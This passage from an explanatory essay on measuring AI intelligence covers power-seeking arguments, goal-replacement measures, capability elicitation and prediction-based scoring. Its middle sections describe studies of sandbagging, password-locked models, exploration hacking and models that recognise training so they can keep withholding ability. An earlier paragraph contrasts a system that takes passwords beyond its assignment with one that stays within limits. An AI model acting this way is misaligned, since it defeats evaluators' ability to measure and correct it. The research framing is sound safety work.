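He does find some tendencies. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions with predictable results, and in many decisions she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them. Suppose she can either keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will make her choose a particular one. If she keeps them, she can take whichever of two outcomes she prefers, while changing them leads to a third. If how much she likes each of the three outcomes is drawn at random in the same way, she will keep her desires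 two times in three.

For similar reasons, Sia tends to choose options that lead to more choices later. This tendency doesn't always favor survival. Gallow imagines that she can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she lives. Other things being equal, she is more likely to play, because playing leads to more possible choices. An examiner who counted survival as a sign of intelligence would give her a lower score for playing.

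In the workshop, a perfect planner's average peak energy depends heavily on which goals it might have. The table gives this average under three assumptions about how the planner gets its goal.

| How the planner gets its goal | Average peak energy |
|---|---|
| A random value for each of the 64 plans | 1.58 |
| A random value for each of the 10 results | 2.9 |
| As much as possible of clips, staples or energy, with equal chances | 5.33 |

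If every plan has its own random value, the planner is equally likely to choose any of them. Its average peak energy is then the same as that of an agent that doesn't think at all, so peak energy can't be used to distinguish them. Sia's desires are like this because they can depend on every detail of what happens, including what she does. Peak energy is a better sign of skill when goals concern only the results, and a much better one when agents always want more of something.

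In a large world, goals as arbitrary as Sia's would take too much memory to store. But a simple goal doesn't always require an agent to gather energy. "Make exactly one staple" is as easy to state as "make as many staples as possible", and an agent can achieve it without charging. An examiner can therefore use Taylor's measure without knowing each agent's goal, but needs a good guess about which goals are common. Gallow's proofs are a reason to make that guess explicit, though they don't show that energy is a bad measure for agents that want a lot of something.

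*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* is more favourable to instrumental convergence, but it finds a limit that matters for measurement. It defines an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and of probabilities of outcomes, that the agent can bring about. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. Survival nearly meets this condition, because a living agent could usually do nothing and get whatever would have happened after its death. Free information meets it too, since the agent can always ignore what it learns. The argument for resources is weaker, because it assumes they help with every goal.

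Most real choices open some options and close others. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can correctly predict, without further assumptions about goals, which of any two positions a random agent is more likely to choose. The proof compares two kinds of position, which we can call a veto and a boost. If there are four possible outcomes, they work as follows:

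- A veto lets the agent rule out one outcome and makes the other three equally likely.
- A boost lets the agent raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2 and gives each of the others a chance of 1/6.

An agent that dreads one outcome and likes the rest equally will prefer the veto, which rules that outcome out, whereas a boost would leave a 1/6 chance of it. An agent that likes only one outcome will prefer the boost, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. Any measure that gives every position a single number must score the veto or the boost higher, or score them equally, and each of these is unfair to some agents.

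This is a serious problem for comparing agents of similar power. It matters less when the differences are very large, since almost any agent would want the ability to bring about nearly any outcome it chose. An agent that gained that ability would score highly on any sensible version of the measure, but an examiner would want to know about its intelligence long before then.

### Objections that matter less for measurement

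*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, 2025) disputes one item on Bostrom's list, the preservation of final goals. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has, because it can pursue the goal properly while it has it, and afterwards the goal is no longer its own.

A critic in the discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* adapts one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, but she will lose this goal after the first day unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it, and the wall stays unfinished. The critic argues that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall at that point and pressing the button is necessary to get one.

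The critic is right if wanting a blue wall means caring about whether the wall ends up blue, as Gandhi cares about whether people die. Another commenter describes agents that don't care in this way, because they judge each future moment by whatever goal they will have then. But these agents wouldn't be indifferent to their goals, because they would give themselves very easy ones if they could. According to Rhyss's reply, the paper accepts that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it and that AI systems may keep their goals for other reasons. It denies only that instrumental rationality requires them to.

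This dispute hardly affects Taylor's measure. An examiner who counted goal preservation would first have to find out the agent's goal, which the measure is supposed to avoid. The other means on the list remain useful when goals change. If the clip-maker charged twice and its goal then changed from clips to staples, it could use the same 4 units of energy to make staples.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues mainly against the stronger claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. Sharadin (2024) also concludes that arguments from instrumental convergence give us no reason to be scared. Both could be right without undermining the measure, which requires only that skilled agents gather more useful means than unskilled ones.

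One of the objections in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* does apply to POWER. Suppose we replace permanent shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move through freely but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it over entering either room. An agent that counted sheep forever would then have more POWER than one that could act in the outside world. We could reply that these states are similar enough to count as one, but the result would then depend on our judgment of which differences matter. An examiner using empowerment would likewise have to judge which observations count as different.

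The paper also points out that agents usually have more than one goal. Its author would benefit from more money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. These scruples would lower an agent's score on Taylor's measure. Suppose two AI systems are equally able to get hold of passwords and computing power, but one respects the limits of its assignment and the other takes whatever it can. The second system will gather more, so it will look more intelligent on this measure.

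## Measuring by replacing the goal, or by prediction alone

A system with scruples would not lose points in this way if an examiner could replace its goals with a new one for the test. In 2014 Kosoy proposed such a measure, called generic intelligence. Her later measure, goal-directed intelligence, leaves the agent's goal in place and searches for it.

### Writing a new goal into the agent

Kosoy imagines a machine with a separate storage device. When the machine starts, the device contains a program for some utility function, with values between 0 and 1. The agent reads the function and acts on it. Its generic intelligence is the utility it can expect to achieve, averaged over the functions that the device might contain and the worlds that might exist. Without her treatment of physics and logic, the formula is roughly:

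I(q) = Σ w(U) · E[U | agent q reads U]

Here q is the agent's program, and w(U) is the weight of the function U. Simple functions and simple worlds count for more, much as simple environments do in Legg and Hutter's measure. But Kosoy's agent doesn't have to work out its task from rewards, and its goal can concern anything in the world.

Each function therefore has to give a value to every possible world, even a world that lacks the things the function is about. Kosoy's example is an agent that cares about patterns in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. If a world follows these rules only in places, the function can value those places as usual and give the rest a fixed value, such as zero.

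Suppose two machines in the workshop both charge twice and make clips. One is the planner with the replaceable goal. The other is a clockwork device that repeats the same three moves whenever somebody switches it on. Optimization power, MEG and peak energy give them equal scores, because those measures use only the plan that the examiner saw. If the examiner changes the goal to staples, the planner makes 4 staples and the clockwork device makes none.

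The table scores five machines by the share of the maximum each achieves, averaged over the goals the examiner might write. The first column uses three goals: to have as many clips, as many staples or as much energy as possible. The second adds the three opposite goals, to have as little of each as possible.

| Machine | Three goals | Six goals |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 1 | 1 |
| Planner that never charges | 0.21 | 0.60 |
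| Clockwork clip-maker | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Clockwork blunderer | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Random plan | 0.11 | 0.50 |

With three goals, the clockwork clip-maker beats the planner that never charges, but only because the list includes clips. With six, every machine that ignores the goal it is given scores exactly 0.5, just as agents that ignore rewards score exactly zero under Alexander and Hutter's theorem. The score of zero was unfair to a clever clip-maker because the rewards didn't change its own goal, but the 0.5 is fair if the examiner really has replaced the goal.

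A device with one stored plan for each of the six goals would tie with the planner. The examiner could tell them apart by choosing an unexpected goal, such as exactly two staples.

Most systems have no storage device for their goals. In the discussion of Jessica Taylor's proposal, a commenter suggested that an agent is more intelligent the more goals it can steer towards. Taylor asked whether a paperclip maximizer can steer towards a world without many paperclips. She supposed that if the maximizer consists of a goal module and everything else, the rest could steer towards many kinds of world, even if the whole agent couldn't.

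The commenter replied that an agent "can" achieve a goal if reinforcement learning on that goal would produce a policy that reliably achieves it. This definition also covers neural networks, which may have no separate goal module. But it needs a limit on training, because enough training could turn a network that knows nothing about staples into an expert on them.

### Training a model before testing it

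The practical counterpart is to fine-tune a language model on a task before testing it. This is one form of elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. To check whether elicitation works, researchers make models with hidden abilities of a known size.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to do well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. By their definition, a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary isn't, because the dictionary supplies the ability.

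On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving math problems, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, required a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full solution gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorize. Examples from one subject usually restored performance in other subjects too, even when those subjects had different passwords. But when the researchers used examples full of mistakes, the models stayed below their hidden level no matter how many examples they were given.

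*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on models of this type. According to its online summary, fine-tuning worked best, putting examples in the prompt worked fairly well, and directly steering the model's internal activity was not effective.

It is harder to identify models that withhold an ability than to make them show it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Jordan Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest, run by AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, to detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than one can. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other team had to identify those two. Without training the models, it classified only one of the five correctly.

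The investigators then fine-tuned the models on one correct demonstration from the test. This fully restored the hidden ability of one sandbagger, and a later check showed that it would have worked on the other. But it also raised an honest model's score on a science test by 10 percentage points, so the investigators wrongly kept suspecting that model.

Training the second sandbagger on a hacking test raised its score by about 36 points, although the password raised it by only 13. An examiner who attributed the whole gain to hidden ability would have greatly overestimated that ability. Training the model on other tests hardly raised its hacking score, so the examiner has to train it on the task being measured.

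An examiner may also be unable to produce a correct demonstration, for instance when the model is more capable than he is. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) finds that supervisors weaker than the model can reliably recover its hidden abilities by combining demonstrations with reinforcement learning. According to the abstract published by MATS, a research programme, demonstrations alone didn't bring out full performance when the supervisor was much weaker, and reinforcement learning alone almost always taught the models to exploit the grading.

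This success depended on the models being unable to tell training from ordinary use. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* reports that training with a very weak supervisor recovered 88% of the hidden ability in mathematics and 99% in science. When the model could recognize training, the figures fell to 36% and 60%. Such a model can answer correctly during training and go back to withholding afterwards, in which case the training has not replaced its goal.

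### When a model doesn't explore

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever a model did in its more successful attempts, so it works only if some attempts succeed. If a model gives a good answer once in a million attempts, there is only about a 1% chance that 10,000 attempts will include one. In the workshop, the clip-maker could repeat its usual plan all year without earning a reward for staples, and the training would have nothing to strengthen.

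Greenblatt and colleagues recovered most of the hidden coding ability by training with rewards alone. They had less success in mathematics when the locked model imitated a model that was very bad at math. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that reward training can fail to bring out an ability if a model explores too little, but that training on worked examples quickly restores the ability.

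Showing the clip-maker a worked example would get it to produce staples, but even a simple device could copy the steps "charge, charge, make staples". The same problem came up in AISI's contest, where one demonstration of tic-tac-toe raised most models' results to nearly 100%. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the demonstrated moves.

The examiner could test whether the clip-maker planned or copied by allowing a fourth move in the workshop. A planner would then charge three times and make 8 staples, while a copier would still make 4.

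### Recovered skill and newly taught skill

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden ability and a missing one can give the same score before training, and that training can raise the score in both cases. They propose to measure how much useful information the model absorbs on the way:

1. Before the model trains on an example, record how many bits of surprise the correct answer causes it. This is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave that answer.
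2. Train the model on the example and go on to the next.
3. Add up the surprise over all n examples.
4. Subtract the surprise that the finished model would have on n new examples.

The result is the excess description length, or EDL:

EDL = Σ surprise before each example − n · average surprise of the finished model

Suppose two models start by guessing at random on questions with four options, so each correct answer carries 2 bits of surprise. After training on 100 examples, both average 0.1 bits. The first model reached that level after one example, so its total is 2 + 99 × 0.1 = 11.9 bits, and its EDL is 11.9 − 100 × 0.1 = 1.9 bits. The second improved evenly, for a total of about 105 bits and an EDL of 95. The two models have matching scores before training and matching scores after it, but the first probably had most of the skill before training.

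One example can be enough because a model that knows several ways to respond only has to learn which one to use. Donoway and colleagues note that a correct reply to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4" or "A simple addition problem". A model that lacks a skill may need to see many separate ideas before it can handle new questions. For a while, each example may then help more than the one before, whereas each further example helps less when a model is recovering a skill it already has.

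Experiments support this distinction. *Bits That Count* (2026) finds that recovering an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters closed 95% of it.

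The workshop example shows why redirecting a planner would take little information. Naming a new goal, whether clips, staples or energy, takes 2 bits, while spelling out a new plan for a clockwork device takes 6. With thirty moves instead of three, the plan takes 60 bits, but naming the goal still takes 2.

However, how quickly a model improves doesn't prove whether it already had the skill. A model can improve quickly just by learning the answer format that the marking program expects, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words that contain the answer. The locked models already had the ability to answer MMLU questions but needed a few hundred examples to recover it, so an examiner who stopped after ten would have underestimated them.

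### Scoring predictions instead of success

An examiner could also leave a system's goal unchanged and measure only how well the system predicts. The clip-maker and the staple-maker, if both are planners, can predict the results of all 64 plans. An agent that thinks charging does nothing would predict only 43 of them correctly.

The computer scientist David Gamez, in *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, proposes a measure of this kind for people, animals and machines. It compares the probabilities that an agent predicts, P, with those that really occur, Q, using a distance called the Hellinger distance:

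H(P, Q) = (1/√2) · √( Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

This is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for a completely wrong one. The agent's score in one environment is:

score = (K / L) · Σ (1 − H(P, Q))

The sum covers everything the agent predicts in all the situations it can tell apart. L is the length of its predictions as a string of data, and K is their length after compression. The fraction K/L gives less weight to simple environments, which are easy to predict. A further adjustment stops two nearly identical environments from counting twice.

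The predictions concern what the agent itself will sense. Gamez imagines a person, a dog and a small robot in the same room. The dog smells things that the person can't, and the robot senses only how far away objects are. It would be unfair to test the person on smells or the dog on colours, so each has to predict its own future states.

Gamez tried the measure on a simulated agent in mazes. The agent could sense adjacent walls, empty squares and rewards, and had to predict what it would sense after each move. The program found the correct predictions by trying every movement in every location, then compared them with the agent's predictions as the agent explored. Gamez calls the total score crystallized intelligence and its rate of change fluid intelligence. The second name is questionable, because an agent that already predicts its surroundings perfectly has nothing left to learn, so its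 fluid intelligence would be zero.

Guessing also earns points. An agent that gives even odds to something certain to happen still gets a match of 0.46. Gamez acknowledges this and suggests subtracting the score of a random guesser.

### Gamez's case against goals and rewards

Gamez argues that success measures don't separate intelligence from strength. Suppose two agents want to move a heavy rock 50 metres and both work out how to do it, but only one is strong enough. The stronger one would score higher on a measure of intelligence based on rewards. Another objection is that an agent could adopt goals that take no intelligence. If a light switches on and off at random, an agent could adopt every possible sequence of flashes as a goal and achieve one by doing nothing. A machine could also directly increase the variable that records its reward.

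These objections apply to a measure that accepts any goal and counts any success, but other measures deal with some of them. Yudkowsky's optimization power doesn't favour the stronger agent if the examiner compares each agent only with random use of its own body. Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence gives no credit for contrived goals, and Legg and Hutter put the reward outside the agent so that it can't simply award itself the maximum. The main advantage of measuring prediction is that the examiner doesn't have to find out, choose or replace a goal.

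A good predictor may plan poorly if it never considers the good plans. Gamez's measure would give it the same score as an equally good predictor that does consider them.

### A predictor that never acts

A system that can forecast everything but takes no actions can't make paperclips, steal passwords or resist being switched off. In that sense it is less dangerous than a much weaker predictor that acts. But somebody could connect it to a simple program that acts on its answers, as in Armstrong's argument about oracles. A high prediction score is therefore a reason to worry about what people could build with a system, even if the system has no goals of its own.

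How dangerous a system is also depends on what it can predict. Gamez argues that machine learning systems are superhuman in their own fields but no threat to humanity, because they predict poorly in areas such as human psychology, the physical world and computer hacking. The attack on Hugging Face shows that this is out of date for hacking. Still, an examiner would learn more about danger from a separate score for each area than from a single total.

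An agent's false answers needn't affect Gamez's measure, because it takes predictions from the agent's internal states rather than its reports. In the maze, Gamez knew which variables held the predictions. In a brain, an observer has to decide which states count as predictions, and could measure single neurons, groups of neurons or even blood. Gamez admits that this choice depends on the observer and that the same problem arises with computers. An examiner who chose the wrong states in a large neural network could miss most of its predictions.

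If the examiner simply asked for forecasts instead, false answers would lower the score. Suppose one system knows that the chance of rain is 90% but says 10%, while an ignorant system says 50%. The first system's match is 0.37 and the second's is 0.68, so the examiner would rank the knowledgeable system below the ignorant one. A written exam would do the same if the knowledgeable system answered wrongly on purpose.

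### Forming goals as part of intelligence

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) object in *Open Ended Intelligence* to any definition of intelligence that starts with an agent whose goals are already settled. They argue that general intelligence begins with forming or identifying problems, before solving them. They want to study how an agent becomes intelligent, including how it comes to have goals and to distinguish itself from its surroundings. Its goals may form only as it interacts with other agents.

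They also reject the idea of one universal goal to represent all others, because any action that served some goals would harm others. Kosoy's measure avoids this problem by giving the agent one goal at a time and averaging only the scores. But it still leaves out how an agent chooses its goals, which is what interests Weinbaum and Veitas. A scientist who finds a question nobody had thought to ask seems to show intelligence in choosing it, and an examiner who gives her the question can't observe that.

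They offer no score for this ability, and it is hard to see how one could work without a standard for which goals are worth forming. Suppose the workshop's owner told an agent to find something worth making, and it chose paperclips. He could grade how well it made them, but to grade the choice itself he would have to use his own view of what is worth having. An agent with different values would then lose points for its goal, as the clip-maker did on the staples test.
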